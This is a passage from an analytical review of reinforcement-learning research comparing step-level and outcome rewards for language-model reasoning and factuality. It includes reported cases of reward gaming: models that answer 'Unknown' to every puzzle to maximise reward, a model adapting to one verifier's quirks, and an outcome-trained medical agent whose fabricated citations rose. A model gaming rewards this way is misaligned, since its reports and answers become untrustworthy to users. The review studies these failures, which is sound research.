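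At test time, each system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. Annotators then checked 200 solutions from each of ten systems, all with correct final answers.

| Starting point | Reward in training | Method of choosing | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answer | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
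| Human solutions | Right answer | Majority vote | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five examples | Right answer | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Right answer | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Five examples | ORM score | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM score | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
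| Human solutions | PRM score | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The best-known finding comes from the first and third rows. A model that learned only from right answers got slightly more problems wrong than one that imitated human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but its right answers more often had a mistake in the working (19.8% against 11.4%). One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The first model worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12.

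Uesato and colleagues call imitation "process-based" because the model learns from every line of a human solution. But nobody grades the model's own steps, so this comparison doesn't involve a step-level reward.

The paper's headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, is also hard to interpret because it compares different models. The 14.0% comes from earlier work in which PaLM-540B was given only a few examples in its prompt. The model that reached 3.4% was first trained to imitate human solutions, then trained on scores from an ORM rather than a PRM.

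An ORM could help improve reasoning steps because it had apparently learned to recognise correct ones. Its scores matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking the steps was easier for the ORM than solving the problem. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

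Choosing solutions with a reward model greatly reduced errors in the steps that a user would see. Trace error fell from 11.4% with a majority vote to 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, all using the same model, which had been trained only to imitate human solutions.

The effect of training is harder to isolate. The fairest test compares the two models that started from five examples and used an ORM to choose answers. Trace error was 12.4% for the model trained on right answers and 5.5% for the one trained on ORM scores. Among the models that started from human solutions and used a reward model to choose answers, the three training rewards gave nearly identical trace errors of 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%. Good examples and a verifier at test time had already removed most of the mistakes, so any benefit from grading steps in training was too small to detect.

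The annotators also often disagreed, and the table averages their ratings. If a mistake counts only when both raters found it, the 12.4% becomes 2.1% and the 5.5% becomes 2.6%, so the advantage of training on ORM scores disappears. The 19.8% and 11.4% become 7.9% and 4.8%, or roughly 16 and 10 solutions out of 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Uesato and colleagues also tested the models without a verifier, letting each write a single solution. Among the models that started from human solutions, final-answer error was 35.0% after training on right answers, 34.4% after training on PRM scores and 31.2% after training on ORM scores. They did not measure trace error in this setting, so it is unclear from their study how often a PRM-trained model writes a false step when no verifier chooses among its solutions.

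A system can also use a reward model's scores to select which problems to leave unanswered. When the system that used a PRM to choose its solutions declined the 30% of problems where the chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining this share of problems cut errors about fivefold with models that had imitated human solutions, and about threefold with the model that had learned only from right answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps are more reliable, but they did not test this explanation.

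### Choosing among solutions to harder problems

Lightman and colleagues used verifiers only to choose solutions, and measured only whether the final answers were right. Their generator, a fine-tuned base GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from MATH. The process reward model (PRM)'s top choice had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model (ORM) did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM did much better than both. Its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions.

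Adding candidates makes it more likely that they include a right answer, but also that they include a wrong one that the verifier overrates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's results got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM's did not.

Both verifiers were also tested on 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, which the generator could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions to choose from for each question, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The ORM did worse than the majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, so its overall lead over the vote came entirely from the competition mathematics questions.

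These large verifiers were not trained on comparable data. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which is biased towards wrong solutions, while the ORM was trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a dataset about ten times as large. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would also have been a poor test because of that bias.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM did the labelling:

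- **Step labels:** the large PRM judged each step, up to the first one it rejected.
- **Whole-solution labels from the PRM:** a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
- **Whole-solution labels from the answer:** a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

At every dataset size, the verifier trained on step labels was the best at choosing among 500 solutions. The verifier trained on whole-solution labels from the PRM came next, and the one trained on final-answer labels came last. Final-answer labels probably did worse than the PRM's whole-solution labels because they mark bad reasoning as good when it reaches the right answer. Step labels did better than the PRM's whole-solution labels because they show where a mistake is.

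Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which whole-solution label makes the fairer outcome baseline, the final-answer check or the PRM's judgment of whether every step passes. Checking the answer is closer to what people usually mean by outcome supervision, but they think MATH exaggerates its main weakness, which is that faulty reasoning can reach the right answer. They prefer the PRM's labels but leave the choice to readers. The final-answer baseline seems more relevant to training methods that only check the answer, because a developer who can label a solution by whether every step passes already has a step verifier.

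The smaller verifiers could also inherit the large PRM's mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents afterwards. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour she moved, so the chance is 1/3. One solution counted only one of these balls and gave 1/6, and the PRM failed to catch the mistake.

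Lightman and colleagues found a clear win for the PRM, while Uesato and colleagues found similar final-answer errors with step and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of step-level data. Uesato and colleagues trained their PRM on 1,560 annotated solutions, while PRM800K covers about 75,000. In the smaller experiments too, a little step supervision gave about the same results as a lot of outcome supervision.

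### When a correct step doesn't help

When a verifier guides a model as it writes a solution, training the verifier on outcome labels can work as well as training it on step labels, or better. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) had a model write several possible next steps, kept the partial solutions that a verifier rated highest, and continued from those. They measured whether the final answers were right, but not whether the steps were correct.

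Their verifier, the OVM, learns from final answers and, like Uesato and colleagues' ORM, estimates a partial solution's chance of success. Suppose a partial solution appears $n$ times in the training data and $k$ of those solutions end correctly. If the verifier gives it the score $v$, the squared error is

$$k(v-1)^2 + (n-k)v^2$$

This is smallest when $v = k/n$, the share that ended correctly. With four successes in ten, the best score is 0.4. Most partial solutions appear only once, so the verifier has to generalise from similar ones.

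Yu and colleagues compared the OVM with two verifiers trained on the same solutions. The PRM learned to predict whether each step was logically correct. Its variant, PRM-O, learned from labels that were positive only for steps that were correct and also contributed to the right final answer. The table shows the share of right answers among the solutions left at the end of the search on GSM8K, before the system chose one.

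| Verifier | What its labels record | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVM | The final answer is right | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| PRM | The step is correct | 65.9% | 69.1% |
| PRM-O | The step is correct and helps | 67.4% | 70.4% |

The OVM and the PRM tied, and PRM-O was slightly better than both. Yu and colleagues argue that outcome supervision is preferable for this kind of search, but on GSM8K their argument depends on outcome labels being less work to collect, because nobody has to annotate the steps.

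The second test was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is $(10-4)\times(13-9)$. The first step $4+9=13$ is correct arithmetic, but the remaining 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24. In this game, the PRM failed to guide the search, while the OVM and PRM-O succeeded. PRM-O needed fewer passes through the training data, but the OVM eventually performed about as well.

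The two tasks differ in how often a correct step is also useful. The labels for correctness and for helpful correctness matched 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, but only 56.9% in Game of 24.

Yu and colleagues also used an ORM and a PRM to choose among finished solutions, where Lightman and colleagues had found a clear advantage for step supervision. On GSM8K, the PRM was slightly ahead with 20 solutions per problem (66.4% against 65.5%), but the ORM was ahead with 100 (71.9% against 70.8%). The ORM also scored higher in Game of 24, although with 20 candidates the difference was within the variation between runs. All these comparisons used one 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show what would happen with a stronger verifier or more step labels.

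A PRM may keep a true step that doesn't help solve the problem, and an OVM, like Monte Carlo labels, can accept a false step that doesn't prevent a correct answer. GSM8K is a poor test for either weakness because its correct steps and its useful steps are almost always the same.

### What VeriGate improved

Agrawal and colleagues used step scores to train the model, and their main results again measure how often answers are right. Their method, VeriGate, falls back on step scores when every answer in a group is wrong. They report that it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

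These figures match the averages of the relative gains on each benchmark, which give a lot of weight to small changes on hard tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.67% to 10.00%, a relative gain of about 50% but only one more right answer on a 30-problem exam. In percentage points, mean accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

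For the smaller model, the paper also compares several ways of using the same PRM.

| Training signal | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Right answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Right answers (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

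When to use the PRM mattered more than how to combine its scores. Using the product of the step scores on every problem produced a much worse model than GRPO did. Using the same product only on problems where all the answers were wrong produced a model that scored within about a point of VeriGate. Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO and uses no step scores, achieved more than half of VeriGate's gain over GRPO.

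The product of step scores hurt the larger model much less, with an average of 40.9% against 42.0% for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues trained this model with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters, and this may have limited how much training could worsen it. The difference in size may also explain the smaller drop.

Another experiment trained the smaller model only on the kind of problem VeriGate was designed for, using 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after one round of GRPO. Mean accuracy was 14.9% with GRPO, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. Step scores clearly helped when the answers provided little to learn from. Even so, training on these problems with VeriGate gave no better accuracy than ordinary GRPO on the full training set.

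Agrawal and colleagues also claim that VeriGate improves the quality of the reasoning, including relative to outcome-only GRPO. Their evidence is the score from a second PRM that was not used in training. It gave VeriGate's solutions an average of 0.142, compared with 0.033 for solutions from the model trained on the product of step scores. The PRM used in training gave the opposite ranking, with 0.201 for VeriGate's solutions and 0.508 for the other model's. VeriGate's model had evidently adapted less to the peculiarities of one PRM's scoring.

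These scores don't count false steps. The second PRM came from Math-Shepherd, whose labels measure whether a solution can still reach the right answer. Fewer than 2% of either model's solutions had the right answer, so the scores mainly describe failed attempts. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained with outcome-only GRPO, so it can't support the claim about that baseline. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which a language model judged whole traces, gives more direct evidence about the reasoning behind right answers, but it tested only an outcome reward.

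### Jumps that contain no false statement

Counting false statements would still miss one kind of bad reasoning, which researchers call a "miracle step". For example, a model may set up an equation, skip the work of solving it and then state the correct solution. A verifier that checks only truth would accept that statement, even though nothing in the trace justifies it. The model may have remembered or guessed the answer.

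A rubric reward can address this by grading the solution against a list of what a sound argument must establish. If the rubric requires a derivation of the equation's solution, stating the correct value is not enough. The grade then depends on missing steps as well as false ones, but someone has to write a good rubric for each problem.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends this approach by grading whole proofs and checking the grader's own criticisms. The second check matters because a grader can reach the right verdict for a made-up reason. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, but the grader rejects it for a nonexistent arithmetic mistake on another line. A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce the invented criticism. If the grader's output then trains the proof-writing model, that model could also learn to change a correct line and leave the possible division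 by zero.

### A case in which every step reward failed

Step rewards can fail even when a program can check the steps exactly. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on two sets of synthetic puzzles. They measured whether the models answered correctly and whether they declined to answer when a puzzle didn't give enough information.

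The first set, GraphLA, consists of linear equations written as statements about restaurant prices. In one puzzle, a crab cake costs $17 and two of them cost $286 less than eight bowls of ramen, so a bowl of ramen costs $40. The model has to link 5 to 14 such equations to find the price in the question, and some equations in the puzzle are irrelevant. In half of the puzzles, the researchers removed a necessary equation, so the right answer is "Unknown". In the second set, GraphLI, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of logical rules.

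GRPO with an outcome reward failed on GraphLA. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which made them right on every unanswerable puzzle and wrong on every answerable one. This strategy can earn more reward than trying to solve the puzzles. Suppose a model gets each equation right 90% of the time and can't tell which puzzles are answerable. It would complete a ten-equation chain correctly about 35% of the time. Since half the puzzles are unanswerable, always attempting an answer would succeed on about 17% of all puzzles, while always answering "Unknown" would succeed on 50%.

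Liu and colleagues tried many versions of step rewards, but none gave the models a useful learning signal, on either set of puzzles or at any of the three model sizes. Step rewards ought to have helped here, because they can give a model credit for the first few correct prices even if it later makes a mistake. The researchers split the traces at sentences, line breaks or explicit step markers. They graded the steps with a language model as a judge, a program that matched intermediate values, or measures based on entropy. They also varied how the step rewards and the answer reward applied to different parts of the output.

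The paper reports that suitable rewards were very hard to design, and that plausible rewards for one kind of puzzle did not carry over to the other. The attempts may also have failed because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer, such as a correct but useless sum in Game of 24. The paper discusses these attempts only briefly and gives no scores, so it is unclear how close any of them came to working. The result is a reason not to assume that exact step checks are enough, but it is weak evidence against any particular reward.

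The models could learn much more than they did with GRPO. Liu and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, adds a complete correct derivation to the model's five rollouts for each puzzle. The other successful approach trained the models on easier puzzles first. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Training | GraphLA: 0.6B | GraphLA: 1.7B | GraphLA: 3B | GraphLI: 0.6B | GraphLI: 1.7B | GraphLI: 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
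| GRPO | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| ANCHOR | 60.6% | 99.3% | 65.7% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 78.3% |
| Easier puzzles first, then GRPO | 50.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |

ANCHOR works because it adds a correct derivation to the group, so the group always contains at least one right answer. If all five of the model's own rollouts are wrong, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the added derivation gets an advantage of +2.24 and each rollout gets −0.45. Without the added derivation, all five rollouts would get an advantage of zero.

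This method, like the imitation of human solutions in Uesato and colleagues' experiment, shows the model true steps instead of grading the steps it writes. It requires a correct derivation for every training question. The program that generates these puzzles can supply the derivations, but a person would have to write them for most questions outside mathematics and logic.

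## Does grading factual claims in the trace reduce fabrication?

In most experiments, models trained with grades on their factual claims made fewer unsupported claims or gave fewer wrong answers. It is less clear how much of this the grades caused, partly because some of the best-known figures come from comparing the trained model with an untrained one instead of one trained on outcomes alone. A model can also make fewer false claims by writing less or declining to answer, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

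### Fewer wrong answers, more refusals

Results for KnowRL, which adds the share of supported facts in the trace to a reward for the answer, show how much refusals can matter. Ren and colleagues tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers fell from 78.00% to 57.67%, while its refusals rose from 20.33% to 40.67%. Each change equals 61 questions, and the number of right answers stayed at 5.

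That is still a reduction in fabrication, because "I don't know" is better than a made-up answer. But a model that gets only 5 of 300 questions right could avoid every wrong answer by always refusing, and it would lose only 5 correct answers. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the model learned to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of questions. It also covers 300 questions from ChineseSimpleQA, a similar benchmark in Chinese.

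| Training of the 7B model | SimpleQA: right / wrong / refused | ChineseSimpleQA: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 / 234 / 61 | 18 / 205 / 77 |
| Format reward only | 6 / 222 / 72 | 17 / 223 / 60 |
| Format and factual rewards | 6 / 242 / 52 | 22 / 226 / 52 |
| Format and answer rewards | 6 / 182 / 112 | 12 / 123 / 165 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 5 / 173 / 122 | 20 / 175 / 105 |
| KnowRL, but refusals get −1 | 3 / 236 / 61 | 21 / 253 / 26 |
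| TruthRL's reward | 4 / 183 / 113 | 11 / 180 / 109 |

The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the factual reward, so comparing them shows the effect of grading the trace. On SimpleQA, adding the reward led to 9 fewer wrong answers and 10 more refusals, but with 300 questions, a difference that small could easily be chance. On ChineseSimpleQA, the model with the factual reward gave 52 more wrong answers and 8 more right ones.

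When refusing earned no credit, the factual reward also failed to reduce wrong answers. When Ren and colleagues combined it with only the format reward, the model gave more wrong answers than with the format reward alone. When they kept the rest of KnowRL but scored a refusal as badly as a wrong answer, wrong answers on SimpleQA were about as common as before training. Refusals rose at first in that version, then fell as the model went back to guessing. Most of KnowRL's improvement therefore seems to come from the +1 it gives for refusing.

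### Teaching refusal through the outcome alone

*TruthRL* (2025) rewards refusal without grading the trace. In Ren and colleagues' implementation, a right answer gets +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. In a group of four rollouts with one refusal and three wrong answers, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If refusals and wrong answers earned the same reward, all four advantages would be zero.

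The same reward can discourage refusal when the model can answer. With two right answers, one refusal and one wrong answer, the refusal's advantage is −0.30. Training therefore encourages the model to refuse questions it always gets wrong and to answer those it often gets right. *TruthRL* reports that refusals nearly disappeared under a binary reward but remained at a meaningful level under the three-valued one.

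On SimpleQA, this outcome-only reward did almost as well as KnowRL for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 61.00% wrong answers against 57.67%. It did better than KnowRL for the study's other model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, with 56.00% against 60.33%. KnowRL's answer reward also encourages refusal more strongly, since guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, compared with one half under TruthRL's.

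Ren and colleagues later repeated the main tests with five sampled answers per question, which gives steadier results than the single answers behind the table. In these tests, KnowRL produced fewer wrong answers than TruthRL for both models on both benchmarks. But TruthRL was more accurate on the questions each model chose to answer in all four comparisons. Refusing more questions would explain KnowRL's lower number of wrong answers.

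After KnowRL training, the Skywork model's refusals removed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. On SimpleQA, its wrong answers fell from 59.47% to 40.20% and its right answers from 4.80% to 3.20%, so it kept about two thirds of each. On ChineseSimpleQA, it kept slightly under half of each. Refusing questions at random would have had almost the same effect. If the model had learned to recognise what it knows, refusals should have removed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

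The one larger model, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, did somewhat better on SimpleQA. KnowRL reduced its wrong answers from 83.00% to 68.33%, and its right answers rose slightly. On ChineseSimpleQA, where the model already got more than a quarter of the questions right, wrong answers fell only from 63.33% to 61.33%. Ren and colleagues did not compare the KnowRL model with an outcome-only version of the same size.

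All these tests score final answers, so they don't directly measure false statements in the traces. During KnowRL training, the share of supported facts in the traces rose, but the responses also became much shorter. Ren and colleagues interpret the shortening as the model cutting out wasteful fabrication on questions it can't answer. But a short refusal contains few claims to check, and Ren and colleagues show no matching curve for training without the factual reward. It is therefore unclear how much more often the model is right when it does state a fact.

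### Does FSPO do better than ordinary GRPO?

FSPO grades each sentence of the trace against supplied evidence and flips the sign of the sentence's advantage when it conflicts with the grade. Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used the sentence grades only for the factual questions. All three improved greatly over their untrained versions.

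| Model, before → after FSPO | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

These gains reflect everything the models learned in training, not just the effect of the sentence grades. All three models started below the 50% expected from guessing on HaluEval-QA, so some of the improvement there may come from learning to answer in the required format, which training with an outcome reward would also teach.

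The main results don't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Li and Ng compare FSPO with GRPO separately, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base and plotting accuracy on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 over the course of training. FSPO finished ahead of GRPO on both. It also beat a version that added the sentence scores to the total reward but did not flip any signs, which suggests that it matters which sentences get the credit. Li and Ng don't give exact figures for either lead, or similar curves for TruthfulQA or HalluQA.

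Li and Ng don't discuss whether HaluEval-QA shares questions with HotpotQA. Any overlap would inflate the gain over the untrained model, but it wouldn't explain FSPO's lead over GRPO, because both trained on the same questions.

The FSPO paper's most direct evidence about the trace is that FSPO's responses scored higher for factuality than GRPO's. They were about the same length, so the improvement can't be due to writing less. The paper does not describe a separate verifier for this test, so the scores probably came from HHEM-2.1, the model that supplied the training reward. In that case, they mainly show that FSPO learned to produce text that HHEM-2.1 scores highly.

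Accuracy on HaluEval-QA improved as the number of factual training questions grew from 1,000 to 2,000, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. Accuracy in mathematics declined with 8,000 factual questions.

Nie and colleagues provide the missing numbers for a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which they trained themselves using only factual questions. On HaluEval-QA, the untrained model scored 45.90, FSPO 48.92 and GRPO 50.90. On TruthfulQA, FSPO scored highest at 37.10, followed by the untrained model at 34.59 and GRPO at 33.29. These results come from only one small model, and its HaluEval-QA scores are all close to chance, but they show no sign of the large improvements in Li and Ng's main results.

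### Answers and traces can move in opposite directions

Nie and colleagues' own method, FaithRL, grades sentences only when the answer is right and regenerates the trace from where it first becomes unfaithful. They trained three small models on 8,000 HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, then tested them on five datasets in which the model answers from a supplied text. They gave GRPO and FSPO 16 rollouts per question to match FaithRL's total.

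In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of answers that a judge model, Qwen3-32B, labeled faithful to the text. The second is the F1 score, which here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 / 44.87 | 81.32 / 60.21 | 90.12 / 69.25 |
| GRPO | 77.29 / 38.71 | 80.00 / 63.73 | 81.80 / 69.90 |
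| FSPO | 69.50 / 54.17 | 81.69 / 61.54 | 90.18 / 69.45 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 / 62.28 | 83.54 / 65.08 | 91.46 / 73.69 |

FaithRL has the highest averages throughout, but the effects of GRPO depend on the model. GRPO made the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's answers more faithful but less accurate, while Qwen3-1.7B's answers became much less faithful and very slightly more accurate. FSPO produced less faithful answers than GRPO with the distilled model but more faithful ones with both Qwen3 models. Results from only one of these models could therefore give a misleading picture of GRPO or FSPO.

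The distilled model's drop in accuracy is surprising because GRPO rewards right answers. More than half of the drop comes from one dataset, TriviaQA, where F1 fell from 51.46 to 34.76. Part of this might be due to the measure, because F1 penalizes extra words. If the reference answer is "1945" and the model answers "Fleming received it in 1945", F1 is only 0.33, although the answer is correct and a judge would call it faithful. Whatever the cause, FaithRL's lead of almost 24 points over GRPO on this model partly reflects an unusually weak baseline.

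Nie and colleagues also tracked the distilled model's faithfulness during training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Under GRPO, the share of faithful answers rose while the share of faithful traces fell. FaithRL did better on both measures. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an outcome reward can make answers more faithful while making the reasoning behind them less so.

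The trace measure is strict, however, because one unfaithful sentence makes the whole trace unfaithful. Only 6% of the distilled model's traces passed at the start, so its pass rate could not fall much. Longer traces are also more likely to fail. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unfaithful, 60% of ten-sentence traces would pass but only 21% of thirty-sentence traces would.

FaithRL's traces were much shorter than GRPO's. During training, the distilled model averaged 337 tokens per sample with FaithRL and 1,027 with GRPO, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 231 and 1,805. FaithRL's share of fully faithful traces may therefore be higher partly because its traces make fewer claims.

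The share of individual sentences that are unfaithful is a better measure, since shorter traces don't automatically lower it. In NewsQA traces with right answers, FaithRL reduced this share from 21.03% to 7.52% for the distilled model and from 8.26% to 5.40% for Qwen3-1.7B. In traces with wrong answers, it fell from 40.64% to 13.87% for the distilled model and from 19.72% to 11.48% for Qwen3-1.7B. These figures compare each model before and after FaithRL training. Nie and colleagues don't report the share for GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required grading the trace.

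The reduction extended to the sentences that mattered most to each answer. To identify them, Nie and colleagues masked one sentence at a time to find the one whose absence made the answer least predictable to the model, then repeated the process backwards through the trace. For the distilled model's correct answers, the unfaithful share of these sentences fell from 19.28% to 5.04%.

### How much do the sentence grades contribute?

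FaithRL combines several techniques, so Nie and colleagues removed some of them one at a time from the distilled model's training.

| Version of FaithRL | Faithful answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 79.77 | 62.28 |
| Without regeneration | 67.19 | 54.31 |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.09 | 54.65 |
| Without the penalty for redundant sentences | 77.88 | 61.12 |

When trained with sentence grades but without regeneration, the model gave answers that were barely more faithful than the untrained model's (66.20) and much less faithful than GRPO's (77.29). Sentence grades alone apparently did little to make the answers more faithful, though this model's F1 score was well above the other two. The table covers only answers, so the grades may have done more for the faithfulness of the traces.

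Nie and colleagues did not test a version that kept regeneration but dropped the sentence grades, which would have shown what the grades add. Regeneration also depends on the verifier, which decides where to cut the trace. The ablation is evidence that regeneration matters, but it does not show that checking the steps is unnecessary.

Regeneration gave the model better examples, but many were still unfaithful. When it was triggered for the distilled model, 88.30% of the original traces contained unfaithful statements, compared with 61.20% of the regenerated ones. The regenerated trace earned a higher reward than the original 83% of the time for the distilled model, but only 66% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B.

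The choice of verifier also mattered, especially for the Qwen3 models. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B, the share of faithful answers after training fell from 83.54% to 76.05% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 91.46% to 83.36% for Qwen3-1.7B. Both of the lower shares are below those of the untrained models. Training on step grades can evidently reduce faithfulness if the verifier is unsuitable.

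The FaithRL paper checked HHEM-2.1 against human annotations of 200 responses and found a precision of 86.14% and a recall of 83.25%. It doesn't report a similar check for Qwen3-32B, which judged both the answers and the traces in the main experiments, and it acknowledges that such judges can be biased or inconsistent. Since Qwen3-32B is not the verifier used in training, FaithRL's gains at least aren't limited to what that verifier rewards.

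### Do harmless false steps cause trouble elsewhere?

A false step that doesn't change the answer to one question could still lead to a wrong answer on another. To test this, Nie and colleagues collected NewsQA examples in which the model had answered correctly despite an unfaithful step. For each example, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions about the same passage, designed to make the model repeat its mistake. They kept the question that the model got wrong most often in five attempts.

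On the resulting questions, the distilled model gave faithful answers 40.52% of the time before training, 52.94% after GRPO and 65.54% after FaithRL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 52.25%, 62.16% and 68.10%. FSPO raised each model's rate by only 2 to 4 points, less than GRPO did.

These figures exaggerate how much harm false steps cause in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that the untrained models had already failed. They also told GPT-5.2 to add distractions and require several checks, which made the questions hard regardless of the original mistake. Equally hard questions unrelated to the false step would have been a useful control. The comparison between GRPO and FaithRL is fairer, since neither trained model helped select the questions. FaithRL's lead suggests that it reads passages more accurately, but doesn't establish that removing false steps from the trace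 was the reason.

### Citations in a medical agent

The largest measured difference between outcome-only training and a reward that includes claim checks comes from *MedAgent-R1*. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, a knowledge graph and research abstracts. Before answering, the model writes an evidence summary in which each claim must cite something it retrieved.

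They give an example of why a correct answer isn't enough. An agent might recommend the right heart drug but claim that it reduces cardiac events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the higher figure might monitor the patient less closely or dismiss other treatments.

Their reward gives credit for a right answer only if every claim passes an entailment check against the passages it cites:

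$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbf{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + \lambda_2 r_{\text{valid}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If every claim's entailment score is above a threshold, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of those scores. Otherwise, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is a fixed negative number and the model gets no credit for its answer. The other two terms reward searches that return relevant material and penalise the number of searches. Without that penalty, the model could attach many passages to each claim to raise the chance that one supports it.

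If a summary has three claims with entailment scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, their average is 0.65, which looks acceptable, but the rollout loses its credit for the answer because the third claim fails. Under KnowRL, the rollout would lose only a third of a point for one unsupported fact out of three.

All three versions of the system in the table use the same underlying model. The fabrication rate is the percentage of claims that have no citation or cite passages that don't support them, as judged by GPT-5.5.

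| Training | Answer accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of filtered examples | 69.64% | 16.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 74.56% | 31.8% |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 75.12% | 4.7% |

The outcome reward raised accuracy by about 5 points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate. A combined quality score, which averages correctness with measures such as relevance and factual support, still rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, hiding the increase in fabrication. The full reward cut the fabrication rate to below its level after imitation without losing accuracy.

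Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model had become less informative. For each of 800 questions, physicians listed the evidence a good summary should contain, and GPT-5.5 measured how well the model's claims matched those lists. The score rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100. A model that avoided fabrication by making one or two safe claims would have left out much of this evidence and scored poorly.

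Chen and colleagues believe that the outcome-only model learned to answer from memory and add a justification afterwards. The figures are consistent with this, but the fabrication rate also counts true claims with a missing or misplaced citation. Since the outcome reward gave no credit for citing correctly, careless citation could explain part of the rise. The full reward also changed the incentives for searching, so some of the improvement may not have come from checking claims.

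This check covers only the evidence summary that the user reads, not the reasoning that the model writes between searches. The experiment is therefore good evidence that grading the claims in an explanation reduces fabrication, but weaker evidence that grading a whole trace does. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage here, so a reduction this large evidently doesn't require assigning credit to individual sentences.

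Pham and colleagues report that the model's reasoning became more accurate and reliable on tasks with a supplied text when they added grades for the faithfulness of each step to reinforcement learning.

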